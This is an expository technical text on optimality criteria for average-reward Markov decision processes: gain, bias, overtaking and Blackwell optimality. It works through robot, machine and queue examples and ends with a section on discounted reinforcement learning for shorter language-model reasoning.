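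The failing machine is weakly communicating, since working is transient under every policy and the machine always ends up in the failed state. Yu and Heidt write that an agent can undo its mistakes in such an MDP, except for transient behaviour, which here covers the machine's entire working life. A constant optimal gain may therefore mean either that the agent can repair its mistakes or that everything it could lose will end anyway.

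If someone replaces the machine, the gain distinguishes the two modes again. Suppose a replacement takes 100 steps, during which the operator earns nothing. A full cycle in the first mode then lasts 1,100 steps on average and earns 1,000, for a gain of about 0.91. In the second mode, a cycle lasts 110 steps and earns 10, for a gain of about 0.09. This calculation suits a factory that can buy another machine, but not cases where what is lost can't be replaced.

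### A leak of one in a billion

The gain can also jump when a transition probability changes by a tiny amount. Suppose each step in Work has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to Trap. The careful robot then ends up in Trap with probability 1, so its gain drops from 1 to 0.

The leak hardly matters for any practical horizon. If the leak has probability ε per step, the expected average over the first T steps in Work is (1 − (1 − ε)^T)/(εT), which is close to 1 when εT is small and close to 0 when εT is large. If ε is one in a billion, this average is about 0.9995 after a million steps, 0.63 after a billion and 0.001 after a trillion. The gain is the limit as T goes to infinity with ε fixed, so εT becomes large however small ε is.

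Wang and Atia give an example in which the gain jumps in the opposite direction. The process starts in a state with zero reward and, at each step, has probability ε of moving to a state where the reward is 1 per step forever. The gain is 1 for every positive ε, because the process eventually makes that move, and 0 when ε is 0.

These jumps occur only when the robot faces the same chance again and again, without end. It takes the gamble only once, so the gamble's gain, 1 − q for a risk of q, moves smoothly to 1 as q goes to 0. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) note in *Beyond discounted returns* that the discounted total, unlike the average, is always continuous in the transition probabilities. With γ = 0.99, the one-in-a-billion leak lowers the value of being in Work from 100 to about 99.99999.

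They also show that when the transition probabilities are uncertain, there may be no worst case for the average. Suppose, for example, that at each step the robot moves from Work to Trap with probability ε and to a haven, where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever, with probability ε². The chance of ending in the haven is ε²/(ε + ε²) = ε/(1 + ε), which is also the gain. The gain approaches 0 as ε shrinks, but at ε = 0 the robot stays in Work and the gain is 1. An adversary minimizing the gain can therefore always lower it by choosing a smaller positive ε, but can never reach 0.

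Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the gain can also jump when the policy changes slightly. If the delivery robot takes the direct route on a random one in a million trips, someone eventually destroys it and its gain is 0, but if it never takes that route, its gain is 4. Lee and Ryu prove that the gain is continuous among policies that give every action a positive probability. Their result does not help with this robot, because every such policy has a gain of 0. This also matters for learning algorithms that keep trying every action.

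Small errors in the probabilities are less of a problem if the list of possible transitions is right. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the long-run average is continuous when the set of possible transitions stays fixed. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) has a similar result for a related class of games. It also gives examples where the set changes and the values still differ by 1 as the differences in probability shrink to 0. Adding a small probability to every impossible transition can therefore cause large errors, because it connects every state to every other. In a problem about reaching a target, *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains, "the problem has disappeared" because every policy then succeeds with probability 1.

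No finite test can show that a transition is impossible. If the robot in Work had a one-in-a-billion chance of falling at each step, an engineer who watched it for a billion steps would still have a 37% chance of seeing no fall. Yet the calculated gain would be 1 if the engineer set that probability to zero, and 0 if the engineer set it to one in a billion.

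## Bias: counting what the average leaves out

The careful and reckless robots' totals after T steps, T − 1 and T − 1001, differ only in their constants. The gain is the slope of each total and leaves the constant out. A policy's bias is this constant. For a stationary policy π and a starting state s,

h(π, s) = E[(r(0) − g) + (r(1) − g) + (r(2) − g) + …],

where g is the policy's gain from s. The careful robot earns 0 on the first step, which is 1 less than the gain, and exactly the gain on every later step, so its bias at Start is −1. The reckless robot's first reward is 1001 below the gain, so its bias at Start is −1001. The difference is the 1000 that the average ignored. At Work, both policies have a bias of 0.

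*Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) describes the bias, h, as the intercept of a line whose slope is the gain, g. Over a long horizon of T steps, the expected total reward either approaches gT + h or oscillates around it.

### An equation for the bias

We can find the bias without adding infinitely many terms, by looking one step ahead. The first term of the sum is r(s) − g(s), where r(s) is the expected reward in s under the policy. The process then moves to some next state s′. One step doesn't change the expected gain, so the remaining terms add up to the expected bias at s′. Moving g(s) to the left-hand side gives

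g(s) + h(s) = r(s) + Σ p(s′ | s) h(s′),

where p(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. This has the same form as the second of the two nested equations, without the maximum, because the policy is fixed. At Start, the careful policy gives 1 − 1 = 0 + 0 and the reckless policy gives 1 − 1001 = −1000 + 0.

The equation alone doesn't determine h. For example, it still holds for the careful policy with h(Work) = 7 and h(Start) = 6. Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, call any solution a "potential" and identify the bias as the solution whose long-run average along the process is 0 from every starting state. The bias meets this condition because the terms from step N onwards add up to the expected bias at step N, and the tail of a convergent sum tends to 0. In the running example, the robot spends the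 rest of time in Work, so h(Work) must be 0. If a policy has several recurrent classes, the equation leaves one free constant per class, and the condition fixes them all.

Applying the equation at each of the first T steps and adding up the results gives

E[r(0) + … + r(T − 1)] = gT + h(s) − E[h(s_T)],

where s_T is the state after T steps. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) uses this to prove that the average over T steps differs from the gain by at most the span of the bias divided by T. The span is the largest bias minus the smallest. It is 1001 for the reckless policy, whose average therefore comes within 0.01 of its gain after 100,100 steps. A large span is a warning that the gain may be a poor guide to what happens over a realistic horizon.

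A stationary policy in a finite MDP always has a finite bias, but a policy that changes over time can fall behind without limit, as the agent with a disaster at every square-numbered step does. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study problems with uncertain transition probabilities and define a "transient value" that covers such policies. It is the lower limit, in the worst case, of the expected total reward minus the optimal gain times the number of steps. They prove that the transient value can't exceed the span of the bias in a worst-case model, which limits how far a policy can get ahead of the optimal gain, but that it can be minus infinity even for a policy that is optimal on average.

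### The matrix form

For a problem with many states, a single formula gives all the biases at once:

h = (I − P + P\*)⁻¹ (I − P\*) r.

Here r lists the expected reward in each state, P holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The (i, j) entry of P\* is the long-run share of time that a process starting in state i spends in state j.

The factor on the right, I − P\*, subtracts the gain from the reward. P\* r weights the rewards by long-run shares of time, which is how we computed the gain g. So (I − P\*) r = r − g, the amount by which each state's reward is above or below the gain.

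Applying the inverse to r − g adds up these excesses over the whole future, giving (r − g) + P(r − g) + P²(r − g) + …, where the Pᵏ term is the expected excess k steps ahead. The matrix I − P has no inverse because it turns any list of equal numbers into zeros, which is also why adding a constant to h still gives a solution. Adding P\* makes the matrix invertible and gives the solution whose long-run average is 0.

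The two-state chain from the first section has rewards of 1 and 2 and a gain of 4/3, so the excesses are −1/3 in state 0 and 2/3 in state 1. Each step multiplies the expected excess by 0.4. The bias is therefore −1/3 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = −5/9 at state 0 and 10/9 at state 1. Since the chain spends 2/3 of its time in state 0 and 1/3 in state 1, the average bias is 0, as it should be.

Starting in state 1 is thus worth 10/9 + 5/9 = 5/3 more than starting in state 0. We can get the same number from travel times. The chain takes 2.5 steps on average to get from state 1 to state 0, and it earns 2/3 more than the gain on each step, for a total of 2.5 × 2/3 = 5/3. *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* (Ortner, 2024) gives a general formula of this kind, which expresses the bias of any unichain process through the expected times to first reach its states.

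### Chains with a fixed rhythm

The infinite sum doesn't converge for every policy. In the earlier problem, the agent collects 3 in state B. In state A, the first policy is to try a free move to B that works half the time, and the second is to pay 1 to move there at once. Both policies have a gain of 1. Under the second, the excesses starting from A are −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on, so the running total alternates between −2 and 0 forever.

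For periodic chains like this one, Cao and Zhang define the bias as the long-run average of the running totals, known as a Cesàro limit. Here the bias is −1. The evaluation equation and the matrix formula still hold. The first policy's running total converges to −2/3, so the first policy has the higher bias at A.

### The best bias among gain-optimal policies

A policy is bias-optimal if it is gain-optimal and no other gain-optimal policy has a higher bias from any starting state. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) notes that a deterministic bias-optimal policy always exists. In the running example, careful and reckless are both gain-optimal, but careful's bias is higher by 1000, so reckless is not bias-optimal. In Lewis and Puterman's example, the biases are 99 for the action that gives 100 and 0 for the one that gives 1.

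The gamble has a higher bias than either of the robot's other actions. It earns 10 on the first step and an average of 0.99 per step afterwards, so its bias at Start is 10 − 0.99 = 9.01, compared with −1 for careful. But bias is used to choose only among actions with the highest gain, and the gamble's gain of 0.99 is too low to qualify.

Without this restriction, the bias would be a bad criterion. It measures each policy's rewards against that policy's own gain, so a policy can improve its bias by lowering its gain. Suppose the robot could also walk straight from Start into Trap, for a reward of 0. It would never earn anything, so its gain and bias would both be 0. That bias is higher than careful's −1, so an agent that maximized the bias alone would disable itself rather than work. When all the policies have the same gain, their rewards are measured against the same standard, and Cao and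 Zhang observe that maximizing the bias then means maximizing the total reward in the initial period.

The same problem appears if we try to measure the loss from individual actions. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* defines an action's Bellman gap as the optimal gain plus the optimal bias in the current state, minus the action's reward and the expected optimal bias in the next state. In a communicating MDP, the gap is never negative, and it measures what the agent loses by taking the action once. For the reckless action, the gap is 1 − 1 + 1000 − 0 = 1000. For the gamble, it is 1 − 1 − 10 − 0 = −10, as if gambling left the agent 10 better off. The optimal bias is 0 in both Work and Trap, so the gap doesn't reflect the permanent difference between them, and we have to use the gain to rule out the gamble before we use the gap.

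### When everything ends

If every policy has a gain of 0, the restriction excludes nothing and the bias is the expected total reward. For the machine that works until it fails, the biases of the two modes are 1,000 and 10, so a bias-optimal operator chooses the mode that lasts a hundred times longer. The bias is also the expected total reward in a task that ends in a state with zero reward, so a robot that breaks things while taking a million steps to cross a room no longer ties with one that crosses in ten.

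The bias also distinguishes careful from gamble when each step in Work leads to Trap with probability ε, even though all three actions then have a gain of 0. A robot that reaches Work earns 1/ε there on average, so the bias at Start is 1/ε for careful and 10 + 0.99/ε for gamble. Careful is better if ε is below 0.001. If ε is one in a billion, its bias is higher by almost 10 million. If ε is 0.01, the robot soon ends up in Trap anyway, and gamble is better, with a bias of 109 compared with 100 for careful.

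The size of the payoff matters in this version. A payoff of 20 million would make the gamble bias-optimal even with a leak of one in a billion, but without a leak no payoff is large enough.

### What does bias mean when nothing is transient?

Lewis and Puterman note that bias optimality is easy to understand when all policies end in the same absorbing state, and harder when all states are recurrent. In the recurrent case, the agent keeps returning to every state, so no initial period can be singled out.

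The A and B problem is of this kind. Both policies satisfy the evaluation equation with the same numbers, h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 2, so an algorithm that computes only the differences between states can't tell them apart. Putting these numbers into the formula for the total reward shows where they differ. Starting from A, the expected total after T steps is

T − 2 × (probability of being in B after T steps).

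An agent in B is about to receive 3 but hasn't received it yet. The first policy spends a third of its time in B, so it is 2/3 behind T on average. The second spends half its time there, so it is 1 behind. These average shortfalls are the two policies' biases. The second policy repeatedly takes a loss of 1 to reach B quickly and recovers it only on the following step. The bias-optimal policy is the one with the least reward outstanding on average.

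Lewis and Puterman (2001) use these relative values in *A probabilistic analysis of bias optimality in unichain Markov decision processes* to turn the original problem into minimizing an average cost, and conclude that bias "implicitly discounts future rewards". Cao and Zhang (2005) derive a similar result for the ergodic case in *Bias Optimality for Multichain Markov Decision Processes*. The biases of two gain-optimal policies differ by the same amount in every state, here 1/3. To find the best of these policies, we can take any one of them, use minus its bias as a new reward, and maximize the gain.

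The sum that defines the bias gives every step the same weight, as Cao and Zhang point out, so it may seem odd to call this discounting. A single bonus of 5 adds 5 to the bias whether it arrives at step 3 or step 300. Delay matters only if the delayed reward keeps recurring. For example, the stream 0, 2, 0, 2, … is the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … delayed by one step, and both have a gain of 1. The running total of reward minus gain is 1, 0, 1, 0, … for the original stream and −1, 0, −1, 0, … for the delayed one, so their biases are 1/2 and −1/2. The delay lowers the bias by 1, the average reward of one step. The resemblance to discounting is only partial, because a discount factor would also reduce the value of the single bonus at step 300.

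### A third equation for multichain problems

The two nested equations identify the optimal gain, but in the A and B problem both actions achieve both maxima. Cao and Zhang add a third equation, which extends Lewis and Puterman's unichain results to the multichain case. It uses a number w(s), the "bias offset", which is minus the sum of the expected biases at all steps from s onwards. A high w(s) means that the agent will spend more of its future in states with little reward outstanding. The third equation is

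h\*(s) + w(s) = max over actions a in C(s) of Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′),

where h\*(s) is the optimal bias and C(s) contains only the actions that achieve the maximum in both earlier equations. If g, h and w satisfy all three equations, then g is the optimal gain and h is the optimal bias.

Cao and Zhang also give an algorithm for finding a bias-optimal policy:

1. Start with any gain-optimal policy and compute its h and w.
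2. In each state, consider only the actions that preserve the optimal expected gain. Switch to one with a higher reward plus expected next h, or with an equal value there and a higher expected next w.
3. Repeat until no state offers a switch.

Each round either raises the bias in at least one state without lowering it in any other, or leaves the bias unchanged and raises w in the same way. The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier policy, and it must stop because there are finitely many policies.

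Starting from the reckless policy, the algorithm rejects the gamble because the gamble lowers the gain, then switches to careful, which is better by 1000. In the A and B problem, suppose the algorithm starts with the action that always moves to B. Under this policy, h(A) = −1, h(B) = 1, and w is 1 higher in A than in B. Reward plus expected next h is 0 for both actions, so the algorithm compares the expected next w. This is higher for the other action, which stays in A half the time, so the algorithm switches to that action and then stops.

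*Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* instead divides the computation into three simple decision problems, each of which linear programming can solve. Yu and Heidt propose an approximate method that estimates the bias, then maximizes the gain with the negative of that estimate as the reward, using only actions that nearly satisfy the optimality equations. Adding equations beyond the third leads to stricter criteria, which Boone and Tuynman describe as a hierarchy ending in Blackwell optimality.

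### Comparing running totals directly

We could also compare policies by their running totals, without computing a gain or a bias. A policy is overtaking-optimal if, against every other policy, its expected total reward minus the other's has a lower limit of at least 0 as the number of steps grows, so any shortfall must eventually become negligible. Careful is 1000 ahead of reckless from the first step onward. It is behind the gamble for about a thousand steps and then stays ahead. Careful is therefore overtaking-optimal in the running example.

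Some problems, however, have no overtaking-optimal policy. The standard example dates from the 1960s and has three states. In state 1, the first action gives a reward of 2 and leads to state 2, while the second gives c and leads to state 3. After that the agent has no real choice and alternates between state 2, which gives 0, and state 3, which gives 2.

| Steps | Total after the first action | Total after the second action | Difference |
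| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | c | 2 − c |
| 2 | 2 | c + 2 | −c |
| 3 | 4 | c + 2 | 2 − c |
| 4 | 4 | c + 4 | −c |

If c is between 0 and 2, the first action is ahead after every odd number of steps and the second is ahead after every even number. Neither stays ahead, so no policy is overtaking-optimal. A weaker version of the criterion rules out a policy only if another policy eventually stays ahead by at least a fixed amount. Both actions are optimal under that version, so it doesn't help the agent choose.

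The average overtaking criterion resolves this by averaging the differences over time before taking the lower limit. The differences alternate between 2 − c and −c, so their average is 1 − c. The first action is optimal exactly when c is at most 1, and the two actions tie at c = 1. The biases are 1/2 for the first action and c − 1/2 for the second, so comparing them gives the same answer. Yu and Heidt note that average overtaking and bias optimality are equivalent.

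Averaging treats odd and even stopping times as equally likely. With c = 0.5, the first action is 1.5 ahead half the time and 0.5 behind the other half, so it is a good choice for an agent that doesn't know when the process will stop. An agent that knew the process would stop after an even number of steps should take the second action.

The A and B problem has the same difficulty, although all its states are recurrent. Starting from A, the difference between the two policies' totals eventually alternates between about 4/3 and −2/3. The first policy is ahead by 1/3 on average, but it never stays ahead of the second.

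In both examples, the totals keep crossing because a periodic chain collects rewards on a fixed cycle. If no stationary policy produces a periodic chain, each policy's total approaches gT + h, and the total of a bias-optimal policy eventually approaches or exceeds that of every other stationary policy. Zhu and Prieto-Rumeau prove that, under suitable conditions, bias and overtaking optimality are equivalent for continuous-time processes, which change state at random times and so can't follow a fixed cycle.

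## Blackwell optimality: agreeing with every patient discounter

If we discount, the reckless robot no longer ties with the careful one. Its loss comes on the first step, which carries full weight, so its total is exactly 1000 lower whatever the discount factor γ. But someone has to choose γ, and the choice can change which action looks best. Blackwell avoided this choice by treating the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it has the highest discounted total from every starting state for every γ between that threshold and 1.

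If 1 − γ is the chance that the process ends at each step, the agent lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. A Blackwell-optimal policy is then optimal for every agent with a long enough expected lifetime.

### Why the ranking settles

Blackwell proved that in a finite MDP the best policy eventually stops changing as γ approaches 1, so such a policy exists. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the argument in two steps.

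The first step is to show that two policies can swap rank only finitely often in a given state as γ varies. A policy's discounted values satisfy v = r + γPv, where r lists the expected reward in each state and P holds the transition probabilities under the policy. Solving this system of linear equations, one per state, gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values from a given state is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. The policies can swap rank only at those values.

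The second step uses the fact that a finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic stationary policies. There are therefore finitely many swaps, and the last one happens at some γ below 1. Between that γ and 1, the rankings don't change, so a single deterministic stationary policy stays best from every state. *Blackwell Optimality*, a set of lecture notes, argues by contradiction. If no policy stayed best, some pair of policies would have to swap places infinitely often, which is impossible because their values are ratios of polynomials.

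Choosing among Blackwell-optimal policies loses nothing, because they all have the same discounted total for every γ. Their discounted values are equal for all γ near 1. These values are ratios of polynomials in γ, and two such ratios that are equal on an interval are equal everywhere. Gain-optimal policies, by contrast, can differ in total reward by any finite amount.

### Gain, bias and the terms after them

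To see how Blackwell optimality relates to gain and bias, split each expected reward into the gain and the excess over it. The gain, received at every step, has a discounted total of g/(1 − γ). The discounted total of the excesses tends to the bias as γ tends to 1. For γ close to 1, the full series is

v(γ, s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + c₁(s)(1 − γ) + c₂(s)(1 − γ)² + …,

where every term after the bias h(s) vanishes in the limit. In the running example there are no later terms. The careful robot's total from Start is γ/(1 − γ), which equals 1/(1 − γ) − 1. The reckless robot's total is 1/(1 − γ) − 1001, and the gambler's is 0.99/(1 − γ) + 9.01. These are the gains and biases from the earlier sections.

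As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so any difference in gain eventually outweighs everything else. If the gains are equal, we compare the biases, then c₁, and so on until a pair of coefficients differs, as we compare letters to put two words in alphabetical order.

Veinott turned this into a ladder of criteria in 1969. A policy π is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π′ and every starting state, the lower limit of

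(v(π) − v(π′)) / (1 − γ)ⁿ

as γ tends to 1 is at least 0. With n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. With n = 0, it leaves the difference as it is, so among gain-optimal policies the bias decides. With n = 1, it divides by 1 − γ, which magnifies a difference in c₁ that would otherwise vanish. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, credit Veinott with showing that the Blackwell-optimal policies are those that are n-discount optimal for every n.

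### The same loss, early or late

The terms after the bias matter when two policies collect the same total at different times. Suppose there are two more routes from Start to Work, each taking two steps and losing 1000 in total. The early route takes the whole loss on the first step, and the late route takes it on the second.

| Route | Rewards | Gain | Bias | c₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
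| Early loss | −1000, 0, then 1 forever | 1 | −1002 | 1 |
| Late loss | 0, −1000, then 1 forever | 1 | −1002 | 1001 |

Both routes have lost 1000 by the time the robot reaches Work, so they have the same gain and bias. The discounted total is −1000 + γ²/(1 − γ) for the early route and −1000γ + γ²/(1 − γ) for the late one. The late route's total is higher by 1000(1 − γ), which is positive for every γ below 1, so only the late route can be Blackwell optimal. The bias offset w, which the previous section used to find bias-optimal policies, is also higher for the late route, at 2003 compared with 1003 for the early one, and c₁ is the sum of h and w.

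Blackwell optimality ranks an earlier bonus above a later one, the reverse of its ranking for losses, even though the timing of a single bonus doesn't affect the bias.

This tie-break is weak. The late route's advantage is 10 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.001 at γ = 0.999999, and any difference in the total overrides it when γ is close enough to 1. If the late loss were 1001 instead of 1000, the early route would be better for every γ above 1000/1001. The tie-break also depends entirely on impatience, and an agent that weighed all steps equally would have no preference between the routes. If the 1000 stands for an injury to a person, it is hard to see why the injury would be better at the second step than at the first.

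Two routes can also tie on terms beyond the bias. Suppose one route earns 1, −2 and 1 on its first three steps, another earns nothing on those steps, and both then continue identically. The first route's discounted total is higher by 1 − 2γ + γ², or (1 − γ)², which is 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. The routes tie on the gain, the bias and c₁, and the first is preferred because its c₂ is larger.

There is a limit to how long such ties can last. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) cites a result from Puterman's textbook that, for some types of environment, n never needs to exceed the number of states minus 2. Allamigeon and colleagues show that with N states and whole-number rewards of size at most W, n of the order of √(N(1 + log W)) is always enough. Bias optimality and Blackwell optimality probably differ little in most practical problems, because a tie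 in both gain and bias requires the totals to match exactly.

### How patient is patient enough?

The definition requires agreement for all γ above some threshold but doesn't specify its value. Here are the discounted totals from Start for the three original actions.

| γ | Careful | Reckless | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9 | −991 | 18.91 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −901 | 108.01 |
| 0.999 | 999 | −1 | 999.01 |
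| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 8,999 | 9,909.01 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which many people would call patient, takes the gamble. The gamble gives 10 more reward at once but loses 1% of the later reward, a discounted loss of 0.01γ/(1 − γ). That loss exceeds 10 only when γ is above 1000/1001, or about 0.999001. The careful policy is Blackwell optimal because it is optimal for every discount factor above this threshold.

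With an immediate payoff of B and a risk of q, the threshold for γ is B/(B + q). A payoff of 10 million with a risk of 1% moves it to about 1 − 10⁻⁹. An agent with γ = 0.999999, whose expected lifetime is a million steps, would take that gamble, and would be right to if it had no other concerns. Very patient discounters also rank the lower actions in the same order as the gain does. For example, when γ is above about 0.99999, the reckless action scores higher than the original gamble.

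In the gamble, too low a γ leads to a policy with a lower gain. Too low a γ can also lead to a worse policy when all the gains are equal, as Dewanto and Gallagher show with a two-state example from Puterman's textbook. In state 2, the agent receives −1 per step forever. In state 1, it can either receive 10 and move to state 2, or receive 5 and move to state 2 with probability 1/2, staying in state 1 otherwise. Every policy has a gain of −1.

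The quick exit has a discounted total of B = 10 − γ/(1 − γ). The slow exit's total, v, satisfies v = 5 + (γ/2)v − (γ/2)/(1 − γ), which simplifies to v = B/(2 − γ). Since 2 − γ is greater than 1, v is closer to 0 than B is. The slow exit is therefore worse when B is positive and better when B is negative, which is the case when γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909. The biases are 11 for the quick exit and 12 for the slow one, because on average the slow agent collects 5 twice and receives the first −1 one step later. The slow exit is thus both bias optimal and Blackwell optimal, but an agent with γ = 0.9 would choose the quick one.

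Dewanto and Gallagher add that γ can also be too close to 1 for a computer, because the term g/(1 − γ) becomes so large that rounding can wipe out the rest. With γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the early and late routes both have totals of about 10 billion and differ by 0.0000001. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the two totals come out the same. Their method avoids choosing γ. It improves the gain until that seems to have converged, then improves the bias while a penalty keeps the policy from giving up gain. They call the result "nearly" Blackwell optimal because the method stops at n = 0.

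### The Blackwell discount factor

Knowing that a threshold exists isn't enough for a programmer, who must choose a specific discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Anyone who knows this value, or an upper bound on it, can solve one ordinary discounted problem with a larger γ and get a policy that is also gain optimal and bias optimal. This method requires no assumption about which states the agent can reach.

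This threshold can be higher than the one in the definition of a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions, each eventually leading to a state that gives 0 forever. The first action earns 1 immediately. The second earns 0, then 6, then −8, for a discounted total of 6γ − 8γ². The third earns 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. The first action is best for γ up to 1/4 and again from 1/2 onwards, and its undiscounted total of 1 is the highest. But at γ = 3/4, the third action's discounted total is also 1, so a program that solved the problem with that γ could return the third action, whose undiscounted total is 8/9. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, although the first action is optimal from 1/2.

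When γ is above the best policy's threshold, other policies can at most tie with it, and a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal can do so at only finitely many values of γ. A programmer is unlikely to choose one of those values. Near them, though, the two policies' totals are almost equal, and an approximate algorithm may return either policy.

They also show that two policies can swap ranks at any even number of discount factors, chosen in advance, in an MDP with only two actions. So a programmer who gets the same policy at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 can't conclude that the ranking stays the same for all higher γ.

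Their upper bound comes from the polynomials in the existence proof. Where two policies swap rank, γ is a root of a polynomial, and they show that 1 is a root of the same polynomial. If all the rewards and probabilities are fractions with common denominator m, we can scale the polynomial to have whole-number coefficients, and two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore less than 1 − η, where

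η = 1 / (2 N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N), with N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2|S| × R × m^(2|S|) × 4^|S|.

Here |S| is the number of states and R is the largest numerator among the rewards, ignoring signs.

For the running example with Start, Work and Trap, |S| = 3, m = 100 and R = 100,000, so η is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰². The true threshold, 1000/1001, is about 0.001 below 1, so the bound is correct but η is about 98 orders of magnitude smaller than necessary. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) would be too slow to use it. Linear programming is still practical because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ, and Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to compute a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time.

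No bound on how close to 1 the discount factor must be for Blackwell optimality can depend on the number of states alone. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove this with an agent that can stay for a reward of 0 per step or lose 1 to move to a state that gives ε per step forever. Moving is Blackwell optimal for any positive ε, but an agent discounting by γ moves only if γ is above 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

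Allamigeon and colleagues get sharper bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. Their survey of earlier work suggests that the threshold can be extreme. In some constructed problems with N states, the required 1/(1 − γ) is on the order of 2^(N/3), which is about a billion for 90 states. A programmer who needs only a gain-optimal policy may have an easier task. According to a 1996 result, 1/(1 − γ) never has to exceed 8WN³ for deterministic problems with whole-number rewards of at most W.

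Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025), in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, leave γ as a symbol instead of picking a number, and rank the ratios of polynomials by their order when γ is just below 1. This gives the first strongly polynomial algorithms for finding Blackwell-optimal policies in deterministic MDPs, and the first subexponential algorithm for general MDPs. Strongly polynomial means that the number of operations depends on the number of states and actions but not on how many digits the rewards have. All these methods assume that the programmer knows the MDP. When a learner has to work from data, identifying a Blackwell-optimal policy may be impossible, and Boone and Gaujal characterize the deterministic MDPs in which it can be done.

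### Shorter answers from language models

The preference for earlier reward, which seems trivial for the robot, has found a use in training language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. It treats the model as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Every response ends, so every policy has a gain of 0, and the expected undiscounted total is the probability p of a correct answer.

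If a correct response takes L steps on average, its discounted value near γ = 1 is approximately

p − (1 − γ) × p × (L − 1).

The first term is the bias and the second is the c₁ term. A Blackwell-optimal model therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among models with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average. Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a policy exists if the set of available policies is finite.

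Three policies illustrate the danger of a low γ. Two always succeed, in three or four steps, and the better of these takes four steps less often. The third takes only two steps but sometimes fails. If the third succeeds with probability 0.9 and the better reliable policy takes four steps 10% of the time, then at γ = 0.8 the third scores 0.72 and the reliable one scores 0.63. At γ = 0.99, the scores are 0.89 and 0.98. The reliable policy scores higher once γ exceeds about 0.91.

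Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reward for correctness, and only over the reasoning tokens, so the model had no incentive to neglect formatting. Because discounted training led to shorter responses, they sampled more of them to keep the total number of training tokens comparable. Responses became substantially shorter on average on GSM8K, MATH and other mathematics benchmarks, while first-attempt accuracy matched that of models trained without discounting.

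They conclude that, up to a point that depends on the model and the problem, there is no trade-off between accuracy and length. The theorem supports this only for policies with exactly the same accuracy. Suppose one model solves 90% of problems in 2,000 tokens each and another solves 89% in 500. The more accurate model has the higher discounted score only if γ is above about 0.999993. At γ = 0.9999, the scores are about 0.74 and 0.85, so training would favour the less accurate model. Real models rarely have exactly the same accuracy, so γ determines how much accuracy training will trade for shorter answers, and the only way to tell whether it traded too much is to measure accuracy.

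### Where no such policy exists

The existence proof relies on there being finitely many states, actions and policies. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that with infinitely many states or actions, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy. Some infinite problems do have one, though. The lecture notes on Blackwell optimality give the example of a server with two queues of unlimited length, where first-class jobs pay more than second-class jobs. At high discount rates, it can be best to ignore second-class jobs and wait for the next first-class job. But if the server can keep up with the arrivals, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to take first-class jobs when there are any and second-class jobs otherwise.

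A Blackwell optimal policy can also fail to exist with only two states if the agent cannot see which one it is in. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, give an example that we can picture as a machine without an indicator light. The machine starts off, and at each step the operator either presses the switch or runs a job. Pressing the switch turns the machine on with probability 1/2 if it is off, and leaves it on if it is already on. Running a job earns 1 if the machine is on and 0 if it is off. The operator never learns the outcome of either action.

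After N presses, the machine is still off with probability 1/2^N. One more press loses at most one job and halves the chance that all the later jobs are worthless. So for any N, a sufficiently patient operator should press once more before starting work. The best number of presses is 6 at γ = 0.99 and 13 at γ = 0.9999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. But an operator who presses forever earns nothing, so no strategy is optimal for every γ near 1.

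Rosenberg and colleagues prove that a weaker property always holds in finite problems of this kind. For any margin ε > 0, some strategy comes within ε of the best possible discounted average for every γ close enough to 1. Here the operator can press enough times to make the chance of failure smaller than ε and then work forever. Alternatively, the operator can keep pressing at ever rarer steps, such as the square-numbered ones. This single strategy works for every ε, though the threshold for γ depends on ε. It is never exactly optimal, because a patient operator would do better to move each press one job earlier.

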